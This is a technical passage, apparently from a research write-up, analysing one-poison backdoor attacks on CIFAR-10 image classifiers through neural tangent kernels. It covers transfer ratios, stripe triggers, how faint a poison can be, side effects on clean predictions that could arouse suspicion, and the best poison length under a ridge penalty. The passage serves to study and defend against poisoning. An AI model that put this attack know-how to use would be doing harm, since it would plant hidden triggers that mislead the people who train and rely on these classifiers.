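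These large ratios require the clean input at 0. Without it, the model could fit the poison with features that the poison shares with its clean twin, and the ratio for ε = 0.1 would be only 0.67. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) uses the same kernel to study a tight cluster of poisons near a triggered input, and assumes that interactions with the clean data are negligible there. Under that assumption, the shift in the prediction can never exceed the size of the poison's label, which rules out the amplification that Hayase and Oh describe.

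The paper does not estimate the remainder for its stripes. The perturbations it plots change each pixel by up to about 0.2 standard deviations of the colour values. If all 1,024 pixels in a picture changed by that much, the perturbation would have a length of 6.4, compared with about 55 for a typical picture. The change looks faint to a person, but whether it is small enough for the first-order approximation to hold depends on how sharply the network's features curve, which cannot be determined from the pixel values.

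An inaccurate expansion would weaken their explanation of why faint poisons work, but not the attack, which doesn't use the expansion. To choose its starting images, the algorithm adds the trigger to every clean training picture, applies the exact equation 4 to each candidate, and picks the one that most reduces the attacker's loss. The later optimisation also uses exact kernel predictions.

### Feature maps without a Jacobian

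The NTK feature map of a very wide network with ReLU units, which are among the most common in practice, is continuous but has no Jacobian. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs, so it is off when z is negative and on when z is positive.

In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, Bietti and Mairal (2019) studied an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of such units. They proved that its feature map is not Lipschitz, because the ratio of the distance between two feature vectors to the distance between their inputs grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. This ratio would stay bounded if the map had a Jacobian.

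The cause is the on-off switch. The gradient with respect to a unit's incoming weights is zero when the unit is off and nonzero when it is on. If the input turns through a small angle θ, a fraction θ/π of the randomly initialised units switch, and each switch makes a jump in the features. Squared feature distance adds up the squares of these jumps, so it grows in proportion to θ, whereas with a Jacobian it would grow in proportion to θ². For inputs of length 1, Bietti and Mairal's formula for the kernel is

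K = 2 cos θ × (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π,

and for small angles the squared feature distance, 4 − 2K, is close to 2θ/π. Two inputs 0.01 apart have feature vectors about 0.08 apart, which is eight times the input distance. At an input distance of 0.0001, the factor is 80.

They saw signs of the same roughness in images. For networks with two convolutional layers, they computed feature distances between handwritten digits and deformed copies. Under small deformations, these distances tended to grow faster for the NTK than for a kernel for training only the last layer, which is consistent with a square-root law.

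A kernel can be Lipschitz even when its feature map is not. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proved that if the kernel is Lipschitz, the feature distance is at most a constant times the square root of the input distance. The square root appears because the squared feature distance is a combination of differences between kernel values, so a bound on those differences controls only the square. One example is the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which has a kink where the two inputs coincide. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) showed that, for inputs on a sphere, the NTK and the Laplace kernel have the same space of functions, with the same smoothness. According to Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, this match also holds for deep fully connected ReLU networks, so extra layers do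 not remove the kink.

Let the poison perturbation have size ε. The self-coupling, which is the squared height of the poison, now shrinks in proportion to ε instead of ε². The coupling to a test input some distance away still shrinks in proportion to ε, because the kernel has no kink between well-separated inputs. Halving ε therefore halves both couplings, and A levels off at a finite value as ε shrinks. The poison might then be unable to change the prediction on a test input with a small positive coupling, whatever the size of ε, a possibility that equation 5 does not allow for.

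The table gives exact ratios for three kernels, each with one clean training input. The poison differs from that input by ε, and the triggered input differs from it by 1 in the same direction. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels have a length scale of 1. The last column uses Bietti and Mairal's kernel, with the clean input at (1, 0), the poison at (1, ε) and the triggered input at (1, 1).

| ε | Gaussian | Laplace | ReLU NTK |
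|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 6.38 | 0.41 | 2.62 |
| 0.01 | 61.0 | 0.37 | 3.22 |

As the poison fades, only the Gaussian ratio keeps growing. The Laplace ratio is exactly e^−(1 − ε) for poisons up to the size of the trigger, so fading the poison weakens its effect, and the best poison has the full trigger. The NTK ratio rises as the poison fades but cannot exceed about 3.31. The two rough kernels differ because the Laplace kernel decays with distance, whereas the NTK grows as inputs move away from the sphere, which strengthens its coupling to the triggered input.

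In a small experiment, Hayase and Oh built a three-dimensional dataset in which the third coordinate was zero for all clean points and the trigger added 1 to it. They then added a single poison. For the Laplace kernel, the best value of the poison's third coordinate was 1, as in the table. For the NTK of an infinitely wide network, the attack became stronger as the value approached zero. When they set it to one millionth, the trigger could flip every test point. A bounded ratio can be large enough to do this, so the result does not confirm that A grows like 1/‖u_p‖. The plots that accompany the example use a ReLU network, and the table shows that with such a kernel, fainter poisons can keep working better while the ratio stays bounded.

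A finite ReLU network falls between these cases. As long as a perturbation switches none of its units on or off, the features change smoothly and A grows like 1/ε. With 10,000 random units in a single hidden layer, turning the input by a thousandth of a radian switches an average of about three units on or off, so the growth resumes only for perturbations much smaller than that. As the width increases, the jumps become smaller and more closely spaced. Holzmüller and Schölpple compare this to a random walk with ever smaller steps, which turns into Brownian motion, a continuous path with no slope anywhere.

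Smoother activation functions avoid the problem. Bietti and Mairal proved that, for one hidden layer and inputs on the sphere, a twice-differentiable activation function gives a Lipschitz feature map if certain averages of its squared derivatives are finite. For softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, the feature distance is at most about 1.75 times the input distance. The self-coupling is therefore at most about 3.1ε², which again shrinks fast enough for A to grow as ε shrinks.

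Hayase and Oh's image classifier uses GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Their optimiser needs the derivatives of the kernel with respect to the poison's pixels. They chose GELU because a twice continuously differentiable network let them swap the order of differentiation and compute these derivatives more than five times faster. GELU's smoothness also guarantees that the Jacobian in their analysis exists, because the features of their empirical NTK are derivatives of a smooth function. Holzmüller and Schölpple showed that fully connected GELU networks of any depth keep this smoothness at infinite width. For a wide ReLU network, equation 4 would still give the exact change in the kernel model's prediction, but halving the poison's stripes might no longer double that change.

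## One poison and many triggered inputs

A backdoor has to work on every truck that carries the stripes. An attacker with one poison gets a single vector u_p, whereas each striped truck has its own u_a and therefore its own alignment. The full form of equation 5 in Hayase and Oh's paper uses the smallest of these alignments:

‖u_p‖ ≤ c × min ⟨u_p, u_a⟩ / ‖u_p‖,

where the minimum runs over all the triggered inputs. The least aligned truck decides how faint the poison has to be.

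An attacker may accept failing to flip a few trucks. Suppose one truck in a hundred has an alignment of 0.01 and the others have at least 0.5. To flip every truck, the poison must be shorter than 0.02. Any length below 1 is enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%, meaning that 99% of triggered inputs receive the attacker's label.

Fading the poison helps only if the alignments are positive. Retraining makes one change to the weights, and that change has to raise the prediction at every striped truck. If some weighted average of the vectors u_a is zero, no change can do this, even with a hundred poisons, because the same weighted average of the increases would also be zero. With ten million features and a thousand striped trucks, such a coincidence is unlikely, so a suitable change in the weights almost always exists. Producing it with one doctored picture is harder, because a CIFAR-10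 picture has only 3,072 colour values, and small adjustments to them can move its features in at most 3,072 independent directions.

### How the base picture changes the trigger's effect

The vectors u_a differ because the Jacobian varies from picture to picture. In a linear model on raw pixels, the Jacobian is the same for every picture, so every truck has the same u_a. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that one poison can backdoor a linear model. The trigger adds α times the poison image x_p to the input, which raises the output by α × f(x_p) whatever the original picture.

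In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the gradient features for a unit's incoming weights are a multiple of the image if the unit is on, and zero if it is off. Adding faint stripes to a picture changes these features only at units the picture already switches on, and two pictures of trucks switch on different sets of units. With random weights, two pictures at an angle θ share a fraction 1 − θ/π of their active units. If the stripes switch few units on or off, this fraction is also the cosine of the angle between the two feature changes, before the residual projection. The fraction is 1 for identical pictures, 2/3 at 60 degrees and 1/2 at a right angle. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, derived a similar factor for how one gradient step at one input affects the prediction at another.

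The base picture matters less when the trigger overwhelms it. Peinemann and colleagues prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks of any depth without biases (constants added to a unit's input). Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so

f(x + αx_p) = α f(x_p + x/α).

As α grows, the input on the right approaches the poison, whatever x is. Suppose the trained network outputs 0.9 at the poison, its output changes by at most 3 per unit of distance nearby, and no picture has length greater than 1. The triggered output is then at least 0.9α − 3, which is positive once α exceeds 3.33. One poison can therefore make the output positive on every triggered input, but the trigger has to be several times stronger than the poison.

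Training on poisoned data can also bring the features of triggered pictures closer together. Granziol trained a deep residual network on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned and measured distances in its last feature layer. The average features of clean pictures from the nine other classes lay between 5.1 and 6.2 from the average for the attacker's class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. Because this network learned its features from poisoned data, we cannot infer from this result how well the vectors u_a agree on features learned from clean data.

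### Dividing the trucks among several poisons

With several poisons, each truck needs only one that aligns well with it. Hayase and Oh use this covering argument to explain why their algorithm made fainter poisons when it was allowed fewer. Adding poisons cannot lower the smallest alignment between any truck and its best poison, and usually raises it, so each u_p can be longer.

Suppose two trucks have u_a = (0.9, 0.1) and u_a = (0.1, 0.9). A single poison along the first axis has alignments of 0.9 and 0.1 with them, so it must be shorter than 0.2 to flip both predictions. If we add a second poison along the other axis, each truck has an alignment of 0.9 with one of the poisons, which alone allows poison lengths up to 1.8. Including each truck's alignment of 0.1 with the other poison raises the limit to 2.

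One poison along the diagonal would be better than one along an axis, because its alignment with each truck is 0.71 and it can be up to 1.41 long. In general, m poisons with perpendicular vectors u_p of equal length L and the same label error change the weights exactly as one poison of length L/√m along their average would. Each of the m poisons can therefore be √m times as long as the single poison they replace. Using several poisons also lets the attacker combine directions that no single picture can produce.

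The covering argument is informal and leaves out conflicts between poisons. A poison that aligns well with one truck may align negatively with another and push the prediction for that one back towards "truck". An exact copy of a poison adds nothing, because the model already fits its label. Hayase and Oh's measurements are consistent with the argument, since the average distance between their optimised poisons and the closest clean pictures grew with the number of poisons. But they measured that distance in pixels, whereas the argument is about the length of u_p.

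### Coupling at a distance

A poison can flip the prediction on a truck image only if the kernel couples the two, and some kernels couple a poison to almost no other inputs. Hayase and Oh compare the NTK with the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance. As the Laplace kernel's length scale σ shrinks, regression with it approaches a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. A poison then affects only the inputs that are closer to it than to any clean training image.

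For inputs on the unit sphere, the Laplace and neural tangent kernels both depend only on the angle between two points. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* breaks each kernel into waves on the sphere and proves that, for a two-layer ReLU network with biases, the strength of the waves falls off with frequency at the same rate for both kernels. This is why the kernels share a space of functions, a result that Chen and Xu (2020) extended to deeper networks in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*. The kernels are not identical, so the same poison can have different transfer ratios under each.

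The NTK and the Laplace kernel behave differently for inputs that are not on the sphere. The same analysis shows that the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network without biases is proportional to the length of each input. Biases add only a term that depends on the angle between the inputs. Lengthening an input therefore strengthens its coupling to other inputs in similar directions. The Laplace kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, so it weakens as they move apart.

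Hayase and Oh plotted the NTK and the Laplace kernel between a fixed point on the sphere and a second point moving away from it, with σ set to about 6.33 so that the curves match at short range. When the second point moves straight outwards, the NTK keeps growing and the Laplace kernel shrinks. When it moves along a tangent, both fall at first, but the NTK soon starts to rise. At distances of 1, 10 and 100 along the tangent, Bietti and Mairal's NTK for one hidden layer, scaled to start at 1, is 0.91, 2.1 and 16, while the Laplace kernel is 0.85, 0.21 and about one ten-millionth.

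### A toy problem in three dimensions

The transfer ratio can be small even when the kernel values are large, because the residual projection may remove most of the coupling. Hayase and Oh's three-dimensional example includes this effect.

Each point has coordinates (x, y, z). For every whole number x from −100 to 100, there is a clean point (x, 1, 0) with label 1 and a clean point (x, −1, 0) with label −1, which makes 402 points in two parallel rows. The trigger adds 1 to z. The attacker wants to flip the predictions for the 201 points in the negative row when they carry the trigger, and may add one poisoned point at (0, −1, z̃) with label 1.

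The best poison for the Laplace kernel, at z̃ = 1, flips the label of only one triggered point. This must be the point at x = 0, because adding the trigger to (0, −1, 0) gives the poison. The neighbours at x = 1 and x = −1 keep their labels, and the poison has a negligible effect beyond a distance of about 10.

For the NTK, a poison with an offset of one millionth flips all 201 triggered points, including those 100 units away.

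A symmetry explains much of the difference. Every clean point has z = 0, so reversing the sign of z leaves the clean data unchanged. The clean data therefore do not constrain features that change sign with z, and the residual projection does not change these features. For a very small offset, they contribute a coupling of z̃ times the rate at which the kernel grows as the poison leaves the plane. The table gives this rate for triggered points at three positions along the row, using the one-hidden-layer NTK and a Laplace kernel with σ = 6.33.

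| Position x of the triggered point | NTK | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The NTK rate levels off at 1, however long the row is. The poison's self-coupling under this kernel is close to 2z̃/π, so these features alone contribute about 2.9 to the transfer ratio at x = 0 and 1.6 at x = 100. Both are above the threshold of 1/2. (Features that do not change sign with z also contribute, by an amount that depends on the whole grid.)

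Ordinary linear regression on the three coordinates is just as easy to attack. Its clean weights are (0, 1, 0), and the poison's only residual feature is its height z̃, so the transfer ratio is 1/z̃ for every triggered point, or one million when z̃ is one millionth. The toy problem therefore shows that the Laplace kernel is unusually local and that the NTK keeps some of a linear model's long-range influence, not that neural networks are unusually vulnerable.

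### The same comparison on photographs

Hayase and Oh also attacked both kernels on the truck and deer pictures from CIFAR-10, starting the optimiser from random images each time. A single poison gave the NTK a training ASR of 100%, meaning that it flipped all of the triggered pictures used to design it, about a thousand trucks from a fifth of the training data. With the Laplace kernel, ten poisons reached only 11%. Both kernels were 93% accurate on clean pictures, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, the two performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks, with average accuracies over 90 small datasets of 82.0% for the NTK and 81.1% for the Laplace kernel.

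The 11% came from a search and may not be the best result possible with ten poisons. A random image is far from every photograph, so an optimiser that starts from one has almost no gradient to follow if the kernel decays quickly with distance. The kernels also differ in more than their decay, because the attack's NTK comes from a trained convolutional network, whereas the standard Laplace kernel compares raw pixels.

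### From the kernel to trained networks

Hayase and Oh conjecture that under the NTK a training point's influence increases with distance, and that neural networks inherit this property. For the NTK of fully connected ReLU networks, coupling provably grows with the length of the inputs, but not with every increase in distance, since it dips along the tangent. It is still a conjecture that trained networks inherit this growth and that it explains their vulnerability to backdoors.

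By contrast, He and Su's experiments suggest that a training point's influence fades with distance in ReLU networks, which they call "local elasticity". They took one gradient step at one input and measured how much the prediction changed at others. On two synthetic datasets, the correlation between this change and the distance along the data was −0.97 and −0.92 for ReLU networks, but only −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size. *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) adds that local elasticity depends on the labels a network is trained on, which the standard NTK ignores.

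He and Su's formula for a two-layer network can reconcile the two findings. In it, the effect of a step is the product of two factors: the inner product of the two inputs (plus 1), which grows as an input gets longer, and the share of active units they have in common, which falls as the angle between them widens. Distance between inputs can therefore strengthen the coupling when it comes from length, but weakens it when it comes from angle. Faint stripes hardly change a picture's length, so growth with length is probably not the main reason a backdoor carries over from one truck to another. The slow decline with angle is a likelier reason, since two pictures at a right angle still share half their active units. Repeating the comparison with the Laplace kernel on pictures scaled to equal length would help settle this.

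A later paper, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), clarifies when the growth occurs, though it studies predictions far from the training data and doesn't consider poisoning. It proves that for an infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network, there is always some training set that makes the average prediction grow without limit as inputs get larger. Adding a single layer norm, which rescales a layer's values to a mean of zero and a variance of one for each input, keeps both the NTK and the predictions bounded. In finite networks with 128 units per layer and one-dimensional inputs between −25 and 25, the empirical NTK at initialisation likewise kept growing without a layer norm and levelled off with one.

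Ziomek and colleagues also point out that when inputs have very many dimensions, the NTK of a ReLU network is nearly constant until the inputs become quite large, so photographs may never reach the region where it grows. A layer norm does not reliably prevent backdoors either, because a bounded kernel need not shrink with distance. Hayase and Oh's attack also worked with one poison on a ConvNeXt trained from scratch, which has layer norms throughout.

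## Effects on inputs the model has not seen, with and without the trigger

The alignment condition assumes that the striped truck at test time is a training picture with stripes added, but the truck will usually be in a new photograph. The effect on new photographs without stripes also matters, because a classifier that starts to mislabel ordinary trucks will arouse suspicion.

### The leftover term

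Hayase and Oh set (I − P)φ(x̃_a) to zero, but for a new photograph it generally is not. Call it the leftover,

r = (I − P)φ(x̃_a),

which is the part of the clean photograph's features that lies outside the span of the training features. (It is unrelated to the Taylor remainders r_p and r_a.) The following extension is not in their paper, but it is short. After the residual projection, the features of the triggered input are now approximately r + u_a, so the transfer ratio becomes

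A ≈ ⟨u_p, u_a⟩ / ‖u_p‖² + ⟨u_p, r⟩ / ‖u_p‖².

The first term comes from the trigger stripes, so for a clean photograph the ratio is just the second term. If a_r is the component of r along u_p, the ratio is (a + a_r)/‖u_p‖ with the trigger and a_r/‖u_p‖ without it.

A clean training picture has no leftover, so its prediction stays fixed, but the prediction for an unseen clean picture can change. With a label error of 2, that prediction changes by 2a_r/‖u_p‖, so halving the contrast of the poison's stripes doubles both this side effect and the attack's effect. Fading the stripes therefore makes the poison stronger but no more selective. The attacker has to change the direction of u_p to flip predictions for striped trucks while disturbing those for plain trucks less.

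Suppose an unseen truck has a leftover alignment of 0.05 and a trigger alignment of 0.1, and the clean model predicts −1 for it with or without stripes. Each cell gives the ratio A, followed by the poisoned model's prediction:

| Length of u_p | Without stripes | With stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 → −0.9 | 0.15 → −0.7 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 → −0.33 | 1 → 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.63 → 0.25 | 1.88 → 2.75 |

The attack fails with the longest poison. With the middle one, the model gives the striped truck the full deer label and still classifies the plain truck as a truck, though with only a third of its former margin. With the shortest, the model classifies the truck as a deer even without stripes. For this truck, the attack works as a backdoor only if the length of u_p is between 0.1 and 0.3.

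A poison labelled "deer" can also make the model classify an unseen deer as a truck. For a deer with a leftover alignment of −0.05, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.33 and −0.25 under the three poisons, so only the shortest poison causes this error.

Faint stripes move the features only a little, so a photograph unlike any in the training set may have a leftover much longer than u_a. This leftover does no harm if it is perpendicular to u_p. The attacker can use kernel values to check whether it is perpendicular for any picture they have.

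Hayase and Oh's optimiser takes leftovers into account, although their analysis does not. Its loss covers about 2,000 clean validation pictures with their true labels, and striped copies of the 1,000 trucks among them, so moving a clean prediction raises the loss. None of these pictures is in the kernel model's clean training set. Suppose every triggered truck has a total alignment t = a + a_r, every clean picture has a leftover alignment of size b, and the clean predictions are exactly 1 or −1. The loss is then lowest at a length of t + 2b²/t. For t = 0.5 and b = 0.05 this is 0.51, barely above the 0.5 that would be best without side effects. For b = 0.25 it is 0.75, which reduces A from 1 to 0.67.

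Leftovers may also help explain why, with few poisons, the attack on the real network worked less well on what they call training examples than on new ones. They suggest that predictions near training points are harder to influence. The leftover term would be one reason, because only u_a couples a striped training picture to the poison. However, they also describe these examples as part of the validation split, on which the network did not train. If so, these examples would have leftovers too.

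A leftover at the poison's own base point is worse for the attacker. Suppose the poison comes from a private photograph whose leftover has length 1 and is perpendicular to u_p and to the test input's features. The self-coupling is then 1 + ‖u_p‖², and

A = a‖u_p‖ / (1 + ‖u_p‖²).

A is largest when ‖u_p‖ = 1, where it equals a/2, and it falls to zero as the stripes fade. With an alignment of a = 0.5, A never exceeds 0.25, so no stripe contrast flips the prediction for the striped truck. The model can fit the wrong label by using other unusual features of the photograph, unless the clean original is in the training set.

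### How clean data tie the effect to the trigger

The two-feature example, in which each picture has a truck feature and a stripe feature, shows most clearly why the clean original matters. If the training set contains only the poison (1, 0.5) with label 1, the shortest weights that fit it are (0.8, 0.4). The model then classifies a plain truck as a deer, with a prediction of 0.8, and stripes add little to the prediction. Adding the clean truck (1, 0) with label −1 changes the weights to (−1, 4), so the model classifies the plain truck correctly and the weight on stripes is ten times as large.

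Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found the same pattern in trained networks, though with many poisoned images. They fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%, while the classifier almost never labelled unpatched test digits as 7.

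Their explanation also uses a ridge regression. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with the task's ordinary content, and because large weights are penalised, the regression tends to attribute the label to that content. Clean examples of the same kind prevent this. In the feature-space picture, they add the shared content to the span of the training features, so the residual projection removes it from the poison, leaving mostly the trigger.

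### Directions that clean data never use

A poison has no side effects if its residual features are perpendicular to the features of every clean input, including unseen ones. All the leftover alignments are then zero, so the attacker can fade the poison without changing clean predictions.

Peinemann and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear models on raw inputs, assuming that every clean input has zero component along the poison x_p. Their Theorem 6 covers classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for an example classified correctly by a sufficient margin, and Theorem 7 covers regression with squared loss. Both include a ridge penalty. In each case, the optimal poisoned model and the optimal clean model make the same prediction for every clean input.

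The proof splits the weight vector into a part along x_p and a part perpendicular to it. The losses on the clean examples depend only on the perpendicular part, and the loss on the poison depends only on the part along x_p. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty is the sum of the penalties on the two parts. Training therefore solves two separate problems, and the one for the clean data has the same solution as without the poison.

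To check this, Peinemann and colleagues added a dimension to their datasets, set it to zero for every clean example, and placed the poison along it. They then compared the clean and poisoned models' predictions, clipped to two decimal places, on 100 random test samples. The total difference was zero in every linear setting. This confirms the algebra on data built to satisfy the assumption, but it doesn't show whether real datasets have such unused directions. Peinemann and colleagues suggest pixels that no image uses and categories that never vary as possible examples.

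The theorems do not cover a striped truck, because clean trucks have a large component along its feature vector. In the two-feature example, an exact fit still predicts −1 for the plain truck, but with a ridge penalty the poison changes that prediction. For λ = 0.01, the clean model predicts −0.99 for the plain truck. A poison at (1, 0.5) changes this to −0.92, and a fainter one at (1, 0.1) changes it to −0.33, although the plain truck is in the training set and has no stripes. The penalty discourages the large weight on stripes needed to fit both labels, so the model compromises between them.

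An unused pixel is not always an unused direction in feature space, but it is for the Gaussian kernel. If the poison differs from a training picture only in a pixel that is zero in all clean data, its kernel value with any clean input is the training picture's kernel value with that input times a constant, and the constant is the same for all clean inputs. The residual projection then cancels the poison's coupling to every clean input, including those the model has not seen.

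A wide ReLU network behaves differently, because changing one pixel can switch on or off units that clean pictures also use. This example uses the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel from the earlier tables and inputs with three coordinates, of which clean data use only the first two. The training set holds one clean truck at (1, 0, 0) and the poison at (1, 0, 0.1) with label 1. Adding the poison moves the prediction for an unseen clean truck at (1, 1, 0) from −0.91 to −0.22, and the prediction for its triggered version at (1, 1, 1) from −0.92 to 3.77. The clean truck's transfer ratio is 0.35, and it approaches 0.45 as the poison's third coordinate shrinks to zero. The ratio stays bounded, and more clean training data near the unseen truck would normally reduce it.

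### Bounds on clean risk

When clean data do use the poison's direction, Peinemann and colleagues turn to a bound on statistical risk, the expected loss between a model's prediction and the best possible one. They define a poisoned distribution that yields the poison with probability 1/n and a clean example otherwise, and prove that

clean risk ≤ 1/(1 − 1/n) × risk on the poisoned distribution,

where both risks belong to the poisoned model. With 10,000 training examples, the factor is 1.0001.

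They adapted the bound from Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. The original has an arbitrary poison share ρ instead of 1/n, plus a term for how far the clean data spread along the trigger's direction. For a single poisoned point, this term is zero if clean inputs have a continuous distribution, because the probability that a clean input equals that point is then zero.

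A factor so close to 1 does not show that one poison does little harm to a model's clean predictions, because the bound never compares the poisoned model with a clean one. The poisoned distribution consists almost entirely of clean data, so the risk on it is (1 − 1/n) times the clean risk, plus a small nonnegative contribution from the poison. Dropping that contribution gives the inequality. A model that mislabelled every clean truck would also satisfy it, since its risk would be high on both sides. The factor also does not depend on the length of u_p, although in the worked example that length determines whether a plain truck is still classified as a truck.

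Showing that the clean risk is low also requires showing that the right-hand side is low. Wang and colleagues assume that the right-hand side shrinks with more data at the same rate as a clean model's risk. They argue that the poisoned distribution is usually of the same general kind as the clean one, so a good learning algorithm should perform equally well on it. This argument is reasonable when the dataset grows and the share of poisons stays fixed, but they leave open what happens when the share shrinks towards zero, as it does with a single poison.

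The bound also assumes that all n training examples are independent draws from the poisoned distribution. The poison then never appears with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so the average risk includes many training runs without an attack. Peinemann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a poison probability of k/n instead. With k = 3, at least one poison appears about 95% of the time, and the factor is still only 1/(1 − 3/n).

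Wang and colleagues have a stronger result for unused directions, those along which the clean data have no spread. A trigger of any size along such a direction succeeds, meaning that the risks on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant multiple of a clean model's risk as the dataset grows. For Gaussian data with some spread in every direction, the trigger's length has to grow roughly like the square root of ln n. These results rely on the same assumption about the poisoned risk and on a fixed poison share.

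### Clean accuracy in experiments

Flynn and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and found that clean test accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, in both logistic regression and a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. For squared loss, they proved that the weights' alignment with the difference between the classes also rises with trigger strength. Fainter triggers therefore do more harm to clean accuracy, which agrees with the direction of the leftover effect, but the mechanism is different. As their trigger fades to nothing, the poisons become ordinary mislabelled pictures, which weaken what the model learns about the classes relative to the noise it picks up from a finite training set. This damage stays finite, whereas a_r/‖u_p‖ has no upper limit.

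Hayase and Oh report high clean accuracy after their attacks. For the image network they attacked with a small checkered patch as the trigger, it was above 92.6% in every case, close to the 93% for the kernel regressions. A ConvNeXt distinguishing the ImageNet classes "slot" and "Australian terrier" stayed above 90% when trained from scratch and reached at least 99% when fine-tuned from a pretrained model. The poisoned models therefore remained usable, but we can't tell how much the poisons reduced accuracy without knowing the accuracy of the same models trained on clean data alone. On the 2,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures of trucks and deer, a loss of half a percentage point would mean ten more misclassified pictures.

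Accuracy also does not reflect changes that do not cross the decision boundary. In the worked example, the poison of length 0.15 reduces the plain truck's margin by two thirds but leaves the accuracy unchanged. Peinemann and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones on seven datasets and found no significant increase in error overall, but a modest loss in some cases. Most of their poisons were long, and the leftover formula predicts smaller side effects for long poisons.

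## Regularisation and the best size of the poison

Hayase and Oh found that the faintest poisons were the most effective. Peinemann and colleagues proved that one poison succeeds if it exceeds a minimum length, and their theorems set no maximum. Both results follow from the transfer ratio once it includes a ridge penalty. The best length then depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the attacker can enlarge the trigger along with the poison. Neither paper makes this comparison. The derivations below are new unless credited to a paper, and they use only the ridge version of equation 4.

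### A ridge penalty and a clean twin

With a ridge penalty λ, the transfer ratio is s(x_p, x_a) / (s(x_p, x_p) + λ), where s contains (K + λI)⁻¹. The added λ raises the denominator directly, and it also increases s(x_p, x_p) because the model no longer fits the poison's clean original exactly.

Call that original the clean twin, and let b be its feature vector. Suppose b is orthogonal to the features of every other training picture, and the stripes add a part u_p that is perpendicular to all clean features. The kernel list k(X, x_p) then has a single nonzero entry, ‖b‖², which gives

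s(x_p, x_p) = ‖u_p‖² + λ‖b‖² / (‖b‖² + λ).

If ‖b‖² is much larger than λ, the last term is close to λ, and the full denominator is about ‖u_p‖² + 2λ. For a triggered input made from a different training truck, the coupling is a‖u_p‖. Hence

A ≈ a‖u_p‖ / (‖u_p‖² + 2λ).

The same result has a more intuitive derivation. The model has to give opposite answers for two pictures that differ only in their stripes. A weight w along the direction of u_p separates the two predictions by w‖u_p‖. The best fit places them equally far on either side of zero, so each misses its label by 1 − w‖u_p‖/2. Minimising the total cost, 2(1 − w‖u_p‖/2)² + λw², gives

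w = 2‖u_p‖ / (‖u_p‖² + 2λ),

and the prediction for the triggered truck rises by aw. When the stripes are strong, w is about 2/‖u_p‖, so fading them increases the weight. When they are very faint, w is about ‖u_p‖/λ. Separating the two predictions would then take such a large weight that the penalty outweighs the gain in fit, and the model leaves both near zero.

The features of real photographs are not orthogonal, so the 2λ in the denominator becomes λ(1 + h), where h is the twin's leverage in the clean model, a number between 0 and 1. This changes the denominator little. The coupling to another truck also gains a term with magnitude at most λ/2, and usually much less.

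### The best length for a fixed trigger

For a given alignment, A is largest when ‖u_p‖² = 2λ. The best length is therefore

‖u_p‖ = √(2λ),

and the largest possible ratio is a / (2√(2λ)). The best length does not depend on the alignment, so one length is best for all the trucks. An error of a factor of two in either direction costs the attacker a fifth of the maximum ratio.

As in the earlier examples, the prediction changes sign only if A exceeds 1/2. No length can achieve this unless

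a > √(2λ).

If the alignment is above this limit, the poison works for any length between a − √(a² − 2λ) and a + √(a² − 2λ). Without a penalty, the range runs from 0 to 2a, which matches the earlier alignment condition.

Take the poorly aligned truck from the earlier example, with a = 0.1. The table gives the poisoned model's prediction for it.

| Length of u_p | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
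| 0.5 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.63 |
| 0.141 | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| 0.045 | 3.44 | 1.24 | −0.59 |
| 0.01 | 19 | −0.05 | −0.90 |

With λ = 0.01, the alignment must exceed 0.141 for a poison to flip the prediction, and this truck's alignment is too low. The best poison leaves its prediction at −0.29. With λ = 0.001, the minimum alignment falls to 0.045, and a poison of any length between 0.011 and 0.189 flips the prediction. The penalty hardly changes the effect of the longest of these poisons but removes almost all the effect of the shortest.

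The limit does not protect the poison's own truck. If the triggered input comes from the clean twin itself, the coupling gains an extra λ, and the prediction becomes

(2a‖u_p‖ − ‖u_p‖²) / (‖u_p‖² + 2λ).

This is positive for any length below 2a, provided that the penalty λ is well below ‖b‖². For a = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it reaches 0.37 at a length of 0.073. A ridge penalty therefore does more to stop a backdoor from spreading to other trucks than to stop an attack on one chosen picture.

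At the best length, the model predicts 0.5 for the poison and −0.5 for its clean, unstriped twin, so the twin also loses half its margin.

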